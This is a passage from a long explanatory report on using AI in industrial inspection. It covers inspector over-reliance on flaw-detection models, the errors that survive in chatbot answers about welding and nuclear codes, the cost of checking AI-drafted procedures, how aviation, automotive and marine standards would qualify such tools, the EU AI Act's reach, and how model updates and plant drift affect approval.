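The most direct remedy is for inspectors to record their own findings before they see the model's. *Trusting the Tool* reports that asking people to decide first reduces over-reliance, and Stein recommends it for conclusions that matter to safety. Sanquist and Harrison describe a similar practice without AI at one inspection company, where two analysts read the same data independently and then compare their results.

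The drawback is that the inspector has to read everything, so the company loses most of the time screening would have saved. The company could still save the second analyst's time. Shearon Harris and Palisades both lacked an independent review, and a model that supplied one would need only a few hours of an analyst's time per vessel head. The inspector should commit to a written report before seeing the model's results. Otherwise the review isn't independent, and the 99.75% in the table no longer applies.

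If inspectors see only what the model flags, making their own judgement before seeing the model's can't help them find a crack it missed. It could still make them less likely to copy the model's description of an indication. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, describes a way to measure this influence by counting how often people change a correct first judgement to match a wrong suggestion. Stein gives a range of 6% to 11% for this in studies of clinicians. An inspection company could measure this among its own analysts if it keeps their first answers.

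Companies can also plant errors, as Bertović did. Stein recommends doing this periodically in blind tests, and cites aviation research in which practice with deliberate failures reduced the bias more than warnings alone but did not eliminate it. Bertović's results are consistent with this, since the warning had no apparent effect and catching an early error seemed to make trainees more careful. The comparison between trainees who did and didn't catch an early error wasn't randomised, though, so careful trainees may simply have caught errors sooner.

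Virtual flaws would make this kind of test fairly cheap to run on ultrasonic data. The organisers would have to insert some flaws outside the flagged regions to see whether analysts miss what the AI did not flag, and remove every inserted flaw before the report reached the plant. One inserted flaw per reactor head would be a weak test of an individual analyst, who would need 29 heads to meet the 29-hit rule. The company would learn more by pooling results across its analysts and watching for a decline over the years.

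A utility might instead have someone reread a random sample of the unflagged data, though no one appears to have tested this in inspection. In EPRI's field trial, the model flagged 140 m of data. Rereading just 5% of the rest would have added about 340 m, more than tripling the inspector's reading, but would have given only a 5% chance of looking at any particular crack the model had missed.

Random rereads are also a slow way to measure how often the model misses flaws. In the earlier example of a plant with 10,000 regions, about one unflagged region in 19,000 contained a flaw. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was no higher than that, readers would have to check about 57,000 unflagged regions without finding a flaw, nearly six times the plant's entire data. Rereading could still reveal that the equipment or the material had changed. A utility could instead reread regions that scored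 just below the model's threshold, which are more likely to contain missed flaws, but it would overlook any crack that the model confidently classed as sound metal.

Making the model's output easy to check probably helps too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, who corrected fewer of an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. An analyst who can open the full scan around a flag with one click is therefore more likely to look at it than one who has to request the file. Explanations have been less effective, but *Trusting the Tool* notes that they can reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is much easier than working it out. This is true of a box around a suspicious echo, but not of a region with no flags, which the inspector would have to search to confirm that it was empty.

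Giving inspectors more time may not make them rely less on automation. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites one study in which people relied more on automation when hurried and another in which they relied on it less. Having inspectors sign the report may not keep them alert either. Stein cites experiments in which people who felt personally accountable made fewer errors of both kinds, but Bertović notes that an effect found in students did not appear in professional pilots, who may already feel responsible for everything they do.

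Any of these remedies could also make inspectors too suspicious. In the earlier example, 97 out of 100 flags were false, so an inspector who dismissed every flag would be right 97% of the time and miss every crack. Limiting the model's false flags would make each flag more worth checking. Bertović cites research suggesting that people stop trusting an aid once its reliability falls below about 70%, but no one appears to have tested where the limit should be in inspection. The developer would also have to meet the limit without simply raising the model's threshold for flagging, which would make it miss more cracks.

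Inspectors need a limit on false corrections for the same reason. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that a test of people who work with AI must measure both whether they catch errors and whether they leave correct output alone. The American Welding Society's formula, *R* = ½(1 + *D* − *F*), could do this if *D* were the share of the model's errors that an inspector corrects and *F* the share of its correct results that the inspector wrongly changes. An inspector who accepted everything or rejected everything would score 0.50. Bertović's trainees corrected about 46% of the planted errors and wrongly changed about 11% of the correct sizes, which gives roughly 0.67, well below the society's 0.90.

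## The work of checking a chatbot's answers

An inspector can check a flag by opening the scan around it, but checking a sentence about an acceptance limit means finding and reading the clause in the right edition of the right code. Inspection companies now have a lot of clauses to check this way, because chatbots look up code clauses, draft procedures and reports, and audit welding documents.

*How to Use AI to Write and Audit Welding Documents* (Davis, 2026), a guide published in the American Welding Society's magazine in August, gives a sample prompt for reviewing a welding procedure specification, the document that sets out how to make a weld. The prompt has the chatbot compare the document with the American structural steel code, cite a clause for each finding, and sort the findings into compliant, noncompliant and needing clarification. A false "compliant" is more dangerous than a false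 "noncompliant" because it gives the inspector no reason to look up the clause, while a false "noncompliant" wastes only the few minutes it takes to look it up and find nothing wrong. Davis warns that chatbots can cite clauses that don't exist, and that the people who approve a document remain responsible for it.

### Anita and Clark

ASNT has since built Anita, a chatbot much like the one Aldrin proposed, and offers it in a premium membership tier. ASNT says it trained Anita on its books, conference papers and website, and on industry standards and codes, but not on general internet content. The underlying language model was almost certainly trained on more than that, because these sources contain too little text to teach a model fluent English. ASNT probably means that Anita takes its answers only from these sources.

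Anita meets Aldrin's condition that the chatbot cite its sources. It partly meets the one about correcting bad answers, because users can give an answer a thumbs-down and explain what was wrong. It's unclear whether its answers are consistently correct, because ASNT doesn't appear to have published any accuracy figure. ASNT tells users they can trust the responses because the material is verified, but also to "double-check any important details".

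The American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC) released a similar chatbot, Clark, in June 2025. AISC says Clark searches hundreds of thousands of pages of its manuals, standards and design guides, and shows where it found the answer. According to *AISC's New Chatbot Guides Structural Steel Design* (2025), it also provides links to the source pages and images of them. AISC deliberately kept the scope small. Its vice-president of engineering, Christopher Raebel, said that Clark "does not do design for you". When the head of another trade association asked about cold-formed steel, which AISC's standards did not yet cover, Clark could provide little information. Since September 2026, Clark has asked members for clarification when a question is ambiguous. That might help when people leave out details the chatbot needs, as they did in the medical study described earlier.

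When Clark was released, AISC described the chatbot as "for testing purposes only at this time", according to Building Design+Construction's *AISC releases AI chatbot, Clark*. AISC doesn't appear to have published test results.

### Errors that survive a citation

Chatbots like these normally use retrieval, so they can cite the passages the search found. The citations make an answer easier to check, but it can still be wrong in several ways.

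Mapes, Giraud and colleagues (2025), in *AI for Interpreting Nuclear Power Plant Documents for Power Uprates*, tested a chatbot that retrieved information from 6,662 pages about one American nuclear plant. Asked for the design pressure of the containment, the structure around the reactor, the chatbot answered 55 pounds per square inch instead of 54. It had found that number in a generic document for plants of the same type, in square brackets that probably marked it as a placeholder. When the team reworded the question, the chatbot gave the right pressure but cited a table that does not contain it. In another answer, it correctly said that a spray system lowers the pressure, but expanded MSLB ("main steam line break") as "minor stationary leak".

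The team chose the examples to illustrate types of failure, so they don't show how often such failures occur. The team also used a small Microsoft model that is now old, but a better model could still be given the generic document. A hurried checker who followed the citation would find a real page with 55 on it.

Old editions cause similar trouble. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) tested five models on 59 serious mistakes in European Union laws that the EU had later corrected, showing them the original and corrected wording side by side. The models picked the corrected version 53% of the time, little better than chance, and naming the law made no difference. When Gracia added dates and labelled the correction, the four larger models chose it 99% to 100% of the time. Another AI model wrote the questions and judged the answers with very little human review,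 but a choice between two known texts is easy to mark.

Checking does not help if the checker uses the superseded text. The French version of one directive first set a minimum of one year for keeping records, and a correction changed this to two. Anyone who checked an answer of "one year" against the original text would wrongly confirm it. Old articles in a society's back catalogue carry the same risk, because they can be accurate about the code in force when they were written.

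A chatbot can also quote the general rule and miss an exception. Ju and Lee (2026) explain in *Citation-Closure Retrieval and Per-Rule Attribution for Real-World Regulatory Compliance Question Answering* that people often leave out the circumstance that triggers the exception, so a search for wording similar to their question doesn't find the exception. In the Korean research-funding rules they studied, one answer may depend on a statute, a decree that adds conditions and a notice that sets the amounts. If a welding code had one acceptance table for steady loads and a stricter one for repeated loads, an inspector who asked about a bridge weld without mentioning traffic might get an accurate quotation from the wrong table.

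In other cases the cited clause is real but doesn't support the answer. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of AI search tools, cites an audit that classed about 11% of 98,020 claims as insufficiently supported. A model may also answer from its training and then attach a passage that looks suitable. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites earlier research in which up to 57% of citations were added this way. Some of those citations would still support the answer, but they don't show that the model used the document.

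Calculations can go wrong even when the formula is right. The nonsense dispersion curves that Lesthaeghe got from ChatGPT in 2023 came from working code. ASNT's magazine also reported another of Lesthaeghe's tests, a script to generate shapes for computer models of parts. The script ran after small changes and introduced Lesthaeghe to a useful software library, but it did not solve the underlying problem. Current models are far better at mathematics, but they still depend on the right inputs. A chatbot might calculate the depth of a reflector with the speed of compression waves in steel, about 5,900 metres per second, instead of the 3,240 for shear waves. An echo after 20 microseconds through a 60-degree probe would then appear to come from about 30 mm down instead of 16 mm. The mistake would be obvious in a 20 mm plate, because the calculated depth is more than the plate's thickness, but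 in a 50 mm plate it would send the repair crew to the wrong depth.

### How often the answers are wrong

No one appears to have published a chatbot's error rates on inspection codes. The closest recent evidence is on fire safety. *Towards a Benchmark for Fire Safety Code Interpretation* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on Hong Kong's fire code with 400 multiple-choice and 100 open-ended questions. Most of the commercial models scored between 80% and 90% on multiple choice. Architects and fire engineers rated the open-ended answers of four commercial set-ups and one small open model, and average accuracy ranged from 57% to 66%.

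Those averages include partial credit for flawed answers, so they are not the share of correct answers. The experts gave 80% to an answer that cited a real but irrelevant clause, 60% to one that omitted critical information and 30% to one with fabricated content. An average of 66% could therefore include many answers that nobody should use, and Qiu and colleagues report that most answers had major issues. The researchers also dropped 32 of the 100 questions because the experts disagreed so strongly about them. So part of the difficulty is in the code itself, and even the government department that wrote it may interpret a clause in different ways.

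The models answered without the text of the code, so a chatbot with retrieval should do better. Most of the models date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released stronger ones. The gap between the two kinds of question may remain even as scores improve. EPRI's *How Accurate Are Today's Generative AI Models* (2025) found a similar gap on questions that 94 experts wrote and reviewed for the power industry. Models scored 83% to 86% on multiple choice, but the top models scored 46% to 71% on expert-level open questions. Letting them search the web added two to four points. GPT-5 did best, according to E&E News' *Advanced AI fails test on grid knowledge*.

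The share of individual statements that are wrong is a more useful figure for estimating the work of checking. *Between the Commits* (2026) measured this for two AI programming tools, Claude and Codex, and found that about 94% of checkable facts were accurate. Explanations of how something worked were less reliable. Because a reply usually contains several statements, 23% of Claude's replies and 22% of Codex's contained at least one error. These results are for software, but a procedure with dozens of statements would also be more likely to contain an error than a short reply. If each of 60 statements had an independent 94% chance of being right, only about one draft in 40 would be free of errors.

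### What a draft costs to check

Suppose a Level III needs 8 hours to write an ultrasonic procedure by hand. With a chatbot, producing a draft takes half an hour, including prompting. The draft contains 60 statements based on a code, and checking them at five minutes each takes five hours. Three are wrong and take half an hour each to repair. The total is 7 hours, one hour less than writing the procedure by hand.

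That hour is easily lost. If each check took six minutes instead of five, or if there were five errors instead of three, the saving would be zero. The tempting way to save more is to check only a sample:

| What the Level III does | Drafting and checking | Repairs | Total | Saved | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks all 60 at 5 minutes each | 5.5 h | 1.5 h | 7 h | 1 h | 0 |
| Checks all 60 at 2 minutes each | 2.5 h | 1.5 h | 4 h | 4 h | 0 |
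| Checks a random 10 at 5 minutes each | 1.3 h | 0.25 h on average | 1.6 h | 6.4 h | 2.5 on average |

With a sample of ten, the chance of missing all three errors is (50 × 49 × 48) / (60 × 59 × 58), or about 57%. More often than not, the Level III would find nothing wrong and approve a procedure with three errors. Larger samples don't help much, because the aim is to find every error rather than one. Checking 59 of the 60 statements would still leave a 5% chance of an error in the last.

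A sample is more useful for rejecting a draft than for approving one. If one of the ten statements is wrong, the Level III knows to check the rest or start again. Checking acceptance limits and scan coverage first also makes sense, because a mistake in either could affect every weld. But Tsipursky argues in ASNT's magazine that no gain in efficiency justifies weaker traceability, and a procedure with 50 unchecked statements is hard to defend by that standard.

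The example favours the chatbot in some ways. It assumes that the Level III spots every error, but a Level III with a 90% chance of catching each error will miss at least one of the three 27% of the time. Automation bias would raise that figure. Checking the statements one by one also can't reveal a missing step. All 60 could be correct in a procedure that omits the check for coatings, so the Level III needs a separate list of what the procedure must contain.

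The example understates the time a chatbot can save, because people also make mistakes when they write procedures themselves. If a second person checks every statement in either version, the procedure takes at least 13 hours without the chatbot, and using the chatbot saves at least six. The one-hour saving applies only if the company trusts its Level III to write without such a check.

Better models will reduce the work of fixing errors more than the work of checking for them. If only one statement in 200 were wrong, about a quarter of 60-statement drafts would still contain an error, and a checker would spend nearly 17 hours for each error found, which is longer than most people would stay attentive.

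### Making each check shorter

The second row of the table shows how much depends on the minutes per check. Exact quotations save the most time. If the chatbot must copy the words of the clause beside each statement, ordinary software can compare the quotation with the source and reject any that don't match. This catches invented clauses without human effort, so the Level III can spend the time judging whether the clause supports the statement. Clark's page images also help. Czeszumska (2026), in *AI in Action*, describes an EPRI troubleshooting chatbot that gives the document and page number and displays the text. The checker still needs to read the surrounding paragraphs, since an exception may start in the next one.

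Ju and Lee's system has to name a rule first and then list the statements that follow from it, instead of writing an answer and adding citations at the end. It also follows cross-references from one document to another, which should bring in more of the exceptions. They report substantial gains in finding the right rules and citing them correctly.

The best remedy for wrong editions is to maintain the library. ASNT or AISC could remove superseded texts or label every passage with its edition and date. Gracia's results suggest that larger models would use the labels.

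Tested software should do the calculations. *Automatic Building Code Review* (2025) describes a system in which a language model works out the floor area, building type and code edition from a question, then passes them to COMcheck, an existing program that checks buildings against energy rules. The reviewer then has to check only the handful of inputs, not the arithmetic. In the echo example above, the inputs would be the wave speed, the time and the angle.

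A narrow scope makes a tool's answers easier to check because the checker learns where the tool makes mistakes and needs fewer documents. The NRC has built an assistant for its staff, with companion tools for particular jobs. Nakanishi, in *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Power Uprate Reviews*, says these rely on curated documents and predefined prompts to keep the output reliable and traceable. A narrow tool should also decline questions outside its library. Mapes and colleagues count "I don't know" as one of five types of failure, but it takes only a few seconds of the user's time. In Gracia's test without documents, just one answer in 295 was some form of "I don't know".

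### Checks that share the chatbot's mistakes

Giving the draft to a second chatbot would save the five hours only if the second one made different mistakes, and Gracia's results suggest that chatbots share some of them. When the five models answered the 59 questions from memory, each gave the outdated version between 15% and 24% of the time. If their errors were unrelated, the chance of all five being wrong together on even one question would be under 2%, but it happened on three. On one of those, about plastics that touch food, all five said that a test was not mandatory, although the corrected law requires it.

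These models had probably been trained on the same uncorrected texts. Even two very different chatbots would have the same weakness if they searched the same outdated library. A second chatbot is more useful for a smaller job, such as comparing one statement with one quoted clause from the current edition. Before relying on it, a company would need to test how many planted errors it catches.

Davis recommends challenging the chatbot to defend each position from the code. This can expose a clause that doesn't exist, but the chatbot may also write a fluent defence of a wrong answer. More references don't guarantee that an answer is right. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) cites research in which extra citations made an answer more credible to readers whether or not they supported it. Automatic scores that compare an answer's wording with a reference answer can't replace a human reader. Qiu and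 colleagues tried several, and none correlated significantly with the experts' ratings of accuracy.

### Testing a tool on its own job

Before buying a tool, a company can estimate how many errors the tool will make by testing it on the questions staff will ask. EPRI has started to do this for nuclear work. Czeszumska reported in September 2025 that it had about 300 curated questions with answers from public sources. They cover five areas, including emergency shutdowns, fuel and chemistry, and the qualification of equipment. EPRI doesn't appear to have published scores for this set. *NuclearQAv2* (Yuchi, Kucer and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger set of about 1,240 questions, built by Los Alamos researchers, on which models did well on facts and considerably worse on quantitative reasoning.

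Three hundred questions are enough for a useful overall score but not for precise scores in each area. With 60 questions per area, a score of 90% in one area could mean a true rate anywhere from about 80% to 95%. The marking also matters, because a partly correct acceptance limit could be as harmful as a wrong one. In early tests, EPRI's assistant for dismantling old reactors answered 80% of expert-written questions "correctly or partially correctly".

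ASNT could build a similar set for Anita from questions that members have asked. Experts would mark the answer and the cited clause separately. Some questions should have answers that changed between editions, some should depend on an exception, and some should have no answer in the library, so that the right response is to decline. Testers could also change an acceptance limit in a private copy of a standard. If Anita cited that copy but gave the published limit, it would have answered from memory and attached the reference afterwards.

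Such a test still leaves out the person who checks the answers. EPRI plans pilots in which utilities use AI assistants in their ordinary work and measure accuracy, trust and the effect on operations. If the pilots also timed each check, they would show whether five minutes is realistic.

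## How much evidence a tool needs, and what an update does to it

A Level III who checks every statement in a chatbot's draft needs little proof that the chatbot is accurate, because the checks should catch its errors. One who checks only 10 of 60 statements relies on the chatbot for the other 50. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) makes the same distinction for AI tools that aviation companies use. If somebody fully and independently verifies a tool's output, the tool may not need qualification. If a safety-related job relies on the output without that check, the company should qualify the tool, and greater risk requires more evidence.

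Most safety rules require more evidence when an error could do more harm, and less when something independent would catch the error. *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria Applicable to the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Muhlheim, Ramuhalli and colleagues, 2023) found that American nuclear requirements for AI would depend on its function and on how important the affected equipment is to safety. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later reviewed its regulations and more than 500 guides, and reported in October 2024 that they could generally accommodate AI, though some areas might need clarification.

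### One flaw detector, classified twice

Aviation has the most detailed version of the rule. Developers of aircraft software follow DO-178C, a standard with five levels based on the effect of a malfunction. *DesCert* (2022) lists them as catastrophic (A), hazardous (B), major (C), minor (D) and no effect (E). A companion document, DO-330, covers the tools that developers use to write and test the software. Testing tools need qualification because, as *Industrial-Strength Model-Based Testing* (2013) explains, an undetected fault in the tool could hide errors in the system under test. A fault in a flaw detector could hide a crack in the same way.

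The software level and the tool's possible errors together determine a tool qualification level, from TQL-1 (the strictest) to TQL-5. LDRA's *DO-330 Test Tool Qualification Technical Briefing*, from a company that sells testing tools, gives the full scheme:

| What the tool could do wrong | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an error into the aircraft software, because its output becomes part of it | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
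| Miss an error, when the developer drops other checks because of the tool | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss an error, when the developer drops no other checks | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

These levels don't apply to inspection software, but they are a useful comparison. Suppose a plant uses a model to read ultrasonic scans of a weld whose failure would be catastrophic, the equivalent of level A. If an inspector reads every scan and files a report before seeing the model's results, the model may not need qualification.

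If the model is the only reader, nobody would catch a crack it missed. Read literally, though, the table puts the model in the last row, at TQL-5, the least demanding level. The middle row applies only if the plant also drops another check because of the model, such as a dye test of the surface, and would raise the level only to TQL-4. Aviation rules can be lenient with testing tools because these tools can't put errors into the software and because developers also review requirements, designs and code, whereas a weld may get no other examination for years.

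An inspection code could be stricter. According to AdaCore, another tool supplier, each industry that adopts DO-330 defines its own criteria and levels. But choosing TQL-1 for a sole reader would not solve the problem, because the strict levels require developers to trace a tool's code back to written requirements, and nobody can do that for the fitted numbers in a neural network.

The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, considers whether anyone would notice the tool's error. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) describes how a company first asks whether a fault in the tool could affect safety in a particular use and, if so, judges its chances of preventing or detecting the fault. The two answers give a tool confidence level from TCL1, which requires no qualification, to TCL3, which requires the most. The same model would be TCL3 as the only reader,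 but TCL1 as a second reader if the inspector really works independently.

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, sorts software tools by what they could do wrong. Class T1 tools can't affect the finished program, T2 tools could fail to reveal a fault in it, and T3 tools, such as compilers, could put a fault in. A flaw detector most resembles T2 in both roles. The company must separately assess how much it relies on each T2 or T3 tool, and the two roles would differ in that assessment.

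| Standard | Model as second reader | Model as only reader |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C and DO-330 (aviation) | Possibly no qualification | TQL-5, or TQL-4 if the plant drops another check |
| ISO 26262 (cars) | TCL1 | TCL3 |
| IEC 61508 (general) | T2, with little reliance | T2, with heavy reliance |

The low classifications for the second reader assume that the inspector's reading stays independent of the model, which ENIQ disputes. Bertović's trainees accepted 58% of the flaws that their supposed aid had missed. A company whose inspectors did the same could hardly claim that they would probably catch the model's errors, so under the car industry's scheme the model would move up to TCL2 or TCL3. EASA also warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough.

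A classification covers one use of the tool. *A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework Deployable in Systems and Tools* (2021) explains that qualification applies to a specific application and is the user's responsibility. The supplier can help by providing a kit of requirements, test reports and known error messages. If a plant qualified a model as a second reader and later stopped having inspectors read all the data, it would need new evidence even though the software hadn't changed.

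### Three billion hours without a failure

For the rarest failures, a company could not avoid these classifications by testing the tool until its failure rate was known, because the testing would take too long. If failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of none in *t* hours is e^(−λ*t*). That chance falls to 5% when λ*t* is about 3, so *t* hours without a failure show with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/*t*.

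Aviation's usual targets for whole systems show what this means in practice:

| Effect of the failure | Usual target, per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion |

Three billion hours is about 342,000 years. A thousand computers running day and night would need 342 years, and a single failure would mean starting again with an even longer test.

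Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also concluded that running several separately written programs and comparing their answers would not reduce the testing needed. If three programs each failed once in 1,000 hours, and their failures were unrelated, all three would rarely fail together. But engineers would have to show that the failures were unrelated, which would take as much testing as before at such low rates.

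Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They showed that a program that has run for *t* hours without failing has only about an even chance of running another *t* hours without failing, if the evaluator started with no useful knowledge of it. A much stronger claim needs other evidence, such as how the developers worked. Aviation relies largely on that kind of evidence to approve its most critical software.

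Inspection needs far weaker claims. A model that would miss a crack does no harm if the weld has none, if a later inspection finds the crack in time, or if the part can safely carry it. Suppose one weld in 1,000 develops a dangerous crack during its life, and the owner wants at most one in 100,000 to have a dangerous crack that nobody finds. The inspection programme then has to find 99% of these cracks. Two independent inspections that each find 90% would be enough. The owner could test a 90% claim with 29 flaws, but would need 299 to test the 99% claim that a single inspection would have to meet.

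Airframe engineers build this protection into the inspection schedule. If inspectors can reliably find a 5 mm crack, and the crack takes 12,000 flights to grow from that size to a dangerous length, inspecting every 6,000 flights gives them two chances to find it.

The calculation fails if both inspections have the same blind spot. Suppose a model finds 90% of cracks overall but can never find 5% of them, perhaps because they lie behind a weld. Two inspections would find about 94.7% instead of 99%, and no number of repeats could get past 95%. In the example above, about five welds in 100,000 would have a dangerous crack that both inspections missed, five times the owner's limit. At Palisades, eight ultrasonic inspections missed the same crack, and a visual inspection found the leak. An owner who wants to rely on repeat inspections should therefore vary the method, or at least have a person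 read all the data from time to time.

### Aviation and marine rules in late 2026

Aviation regulators have not finished their rules for machine learning. EASA published its first proposal in November 2025, covering AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist or cooperate with people. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

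In June 2026, EASA also released a draft of its latest technical guidance, which now covers models that learn by trial and error, and advanced automation with limited or no human intervention. A flaw detector that marks places for an inspector to review would probably count as assistance. One that clears a wing without anyone looking at the scan would be closer to advanced automation, which the first proposal doesn't cover.

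The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't appear to have issued certification rules specific to machine learning. Its general software guidance, *AC 20-115D* (2017), is based on DO-178C and lets companies with sound processes under the previous edition keep using them on new projects. The FAA's 2024 AI roadmap distinguishes models fixed before use from those that keep learning in service.

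Standards bodies have been trying to fill the gap since 2019. SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE, which sets European standards for aviation electronics, are writing a joint standard called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), their slides for an FAA meeting, reports that a first ballot brought about 1,800 comments and that the committee was aiming at the time to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Worked examples and other supporting documents are due in mid-2027.

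The first issue will cover only models that developers train on labelled examples and then leave unchanged, and only up to level C, which covers failures with major effects. The slides describe this limit as a precaution against a new technology, but the amount of testing required is another reason for it. The committee wants to judge models largely by measured performance, because nobody can trace their design to requirements. A developer might collect 300,000 failure-free hours for a major failure condition, but not 3 billion for a catastrophic one.

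Even the finished standard won't settle how to approve inspection software, because it covers systems on aircraft and in air traffic control, not a model that reads eddy-current scans in a hangar. It also excludes human factors, and much of the risk in AI-assisted inspection comes from how inspectors respond to the model.

Existing marine guidance comes closer to inspection work. Bureau Veritas, a French company that surveys and classifies ships, published *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (NI692, 2025). One example in the guidelines is a system that draws boxes around corrosion and proposes a classification for an operator to confirm. The company that uses a system must test it on real data, log its operation and define what happens if its scores fall below agreed limits. Bureau Veritas can reject limits it considers too lax.

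The sample evaluation in the guidance is poorly suited to flaw detection. It accepts a model for detecting objects at sea if its accuracy is at least 90%. Where flaws are rare, a program that never flagged anything would easily reach that accuracy. But Bureau Veritas requires developers to justify their choice of measure, so a surveyor could object to accuracy and ask for separate detection and false-call rates.

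The guidance doesn't cover language models, so a shipyard couldn't use it to get a chatbot assessed. Bureau Veritas also notes that there were no international maritime regulations specific to AI as of January 2025.

### Whether the EU AI Act covers inspection tools

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties, including risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight, on "high-risk" systems. Its list of these systems does not name inspection tools. Such tools could come under the Act in two ways, but neither clearly covers most of them.

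One applies to AI that is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift or a pressure vessel, if the product needs an outside body's approval. A model built into a vessel to shut it down when pressure rises would probably qualify. Software that an inspection company uses on hundreds of vessels probably would not, because it is not part of any of them.

The other covers safety components in the operation of certain infrastructure, including supplies of gas, water, heating and electricity. A utility could argue that a tool for occasional inspections doesn't operate anything. A regulator could reply that the tool protects the pipeline or power station and that its failure would endanger people. A permanent monitoring system that raises alarms about a gas pipeline is more likely to count as a safety component than a model that reads scans once every few years.

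The Act originally set the high-risk duties to start in August 2026 for infrastructure and other listed uses, and in August 2027 for products. Under the EU's revision, they should start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for products. Some other new rules apply from 2 December 2026, according to *Europe's AI Rules Are Changing Again* (2026), a blog post by the research project THEMIS 5.0.

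Aviation is a partial exception. Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's basic aviation law so that the Act's requirements apply to aviation through EASA's own rules. EASA presents its November 2025 proposal as a response to the Act, so that proposal is the first place for an aircraft maintenance company to look.

### A new version is a new candidate

A better average can hide new failures. Suppose a developer tests two versions of a model on the same 1,000 flaws:

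| | New version finds | New version misses |
|---|---|---|
| Old version found | 935 | 15 |
| Old version missed | 25 | 25 |

The new version finds 960 flaws, up from 950, but it misses 15 that the old version found. If those 15 are all the same type of crack, a plant where that type is common would be worse off with the update. In PNNL's tests, the newer version of Trueflaw's Box found every flaw but made more false calls.

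A short test could easily overlook the 15. If a qualification body tried the new version on 60 flaws chosen at random, there would be about a 40% chance that none was of a kind the new version handles worse. Finding no losses among 60 flaws supports only a claim that the update worsens performance on fewer than about 5% of flaws. The body should compare the versions flaw by flaw and add flaws of any type that the new training data might affect.

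An update can also change how often a part needs inspecting. In the airframe example, suppose the new version reliably finds cracks only once they reach 8 mm, instead of 5 mm, and a crack takes 4,000 flights to grow between those sizes. That leaves 8,000 flights before the crack becomes dangerous, so the airline would have to inspect every 4,000 flights instead of every 6,000 to keep two chances of finding it. Fewer false calls might not justify the extra inspections.

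Some of the evidence for the old version still applies to the new one. The mock-ups are still valid, and so is the physical reasoning about the probe if the scan hasn't changed. Running the new version on recorded scans takes hours, whereas retesting a team of inspectors takes days. Secret data is the scarce resource, because the developer learns something about the flaws from each test, even if the only result is a pass or a fail. If a body had 240 secret flaws and used 60 for each test, it could test four versions before it had to reuse any flaws or make more.

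Under ENIQ's scheme, a copy of the model learns while the approved version stays fixed, so the developer can test an update before it replaces the approved version. The developer can run the copy on the same scans, withhold its results from the inspectors until they have signed the report, and then have an expert examine every disagreement. A crack that only the copy flagged would be strong evidence for the update, and the developer would need to tell the plant immediately.

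The copy can also inherit the approved model's blind spots. If inspectors see only what the approved model flags, they will report everything else as sound. A crack that the model missed would then enter the new training data labeled as sound metal, and the copy would learn to ignore similar cracks. To avoid this, the company should train the copy only on data that a person has read in full or that come from specimens with known flaws.

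### When the plant changes and the model stays the same

A model can become unreliable even if it is never updated. For example, a plant might buy new probes, or its tubes might collect deposits that weaken the echoes. ENIQ recommends watching the false-call rate, which can give an early warning.

In the earlier example of a plant with 10,000 regions, a false-call rate of 3% gives about 300 false calls. If they were independent, chance alone would rarely push the number outside 250 to 350, so a count of 400 would call for an investigation. But false calls tend to cluster, since one rough weld can cause dozens, so a plant should set its limits from several past inspections. The total number of flags gives a quicker warning than the number of false calls, because inspectors have to review the flags to learn which are false, and nearly all of them are.

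A warning is useful only if the plant has decided beforehand how to respond. Bureau Veritas recommends that users define how they will detect each problem, what the system will do automatically and which operators it will notify. For vessel-head inspections, analysts should read all the data while the reactor is still shut down. A utility that had planned its outage around a three-hour review would need enough qualified analysts on call for a review of several days.

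Bureau Veritas also wants users to monitor how operators interact with the system. An inspection company could record how often analysts open the full scan around a flag. If that fell from 80% of flags to 10% over two years, the original trial would no longer match how the company works, even if the software and the welds had not changed.

### Approving a hosted chatbot

A chatbot that runs on its developer's servers is hard to approve because the customer doesn't control the version. The developer can change the model, its hidden instructions or its search system overnight. In the software testing study, two slightly different versions of GPT-5 scored 23 points apart on one exam, so a company that approved the better version could have ended up using the worse one.

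The chatbot's document library also changes. When a code committee publishes a new edition, a society has to update its chatbot or let it give outdated answers. An approved version would therefore have to specify the model, the instructions, the search settings and the documents. For a tool like ASNT's Anita, the society controls the documents, but an outside company may control the model.

Some developers let customers choose a dated version, which helps until the developer withdraws it. A company can also ask for a contract that requires notice of model changes, or run a downloadable model on its own computers. The last option gives it the most control, but the model is usually somewhat weaker.

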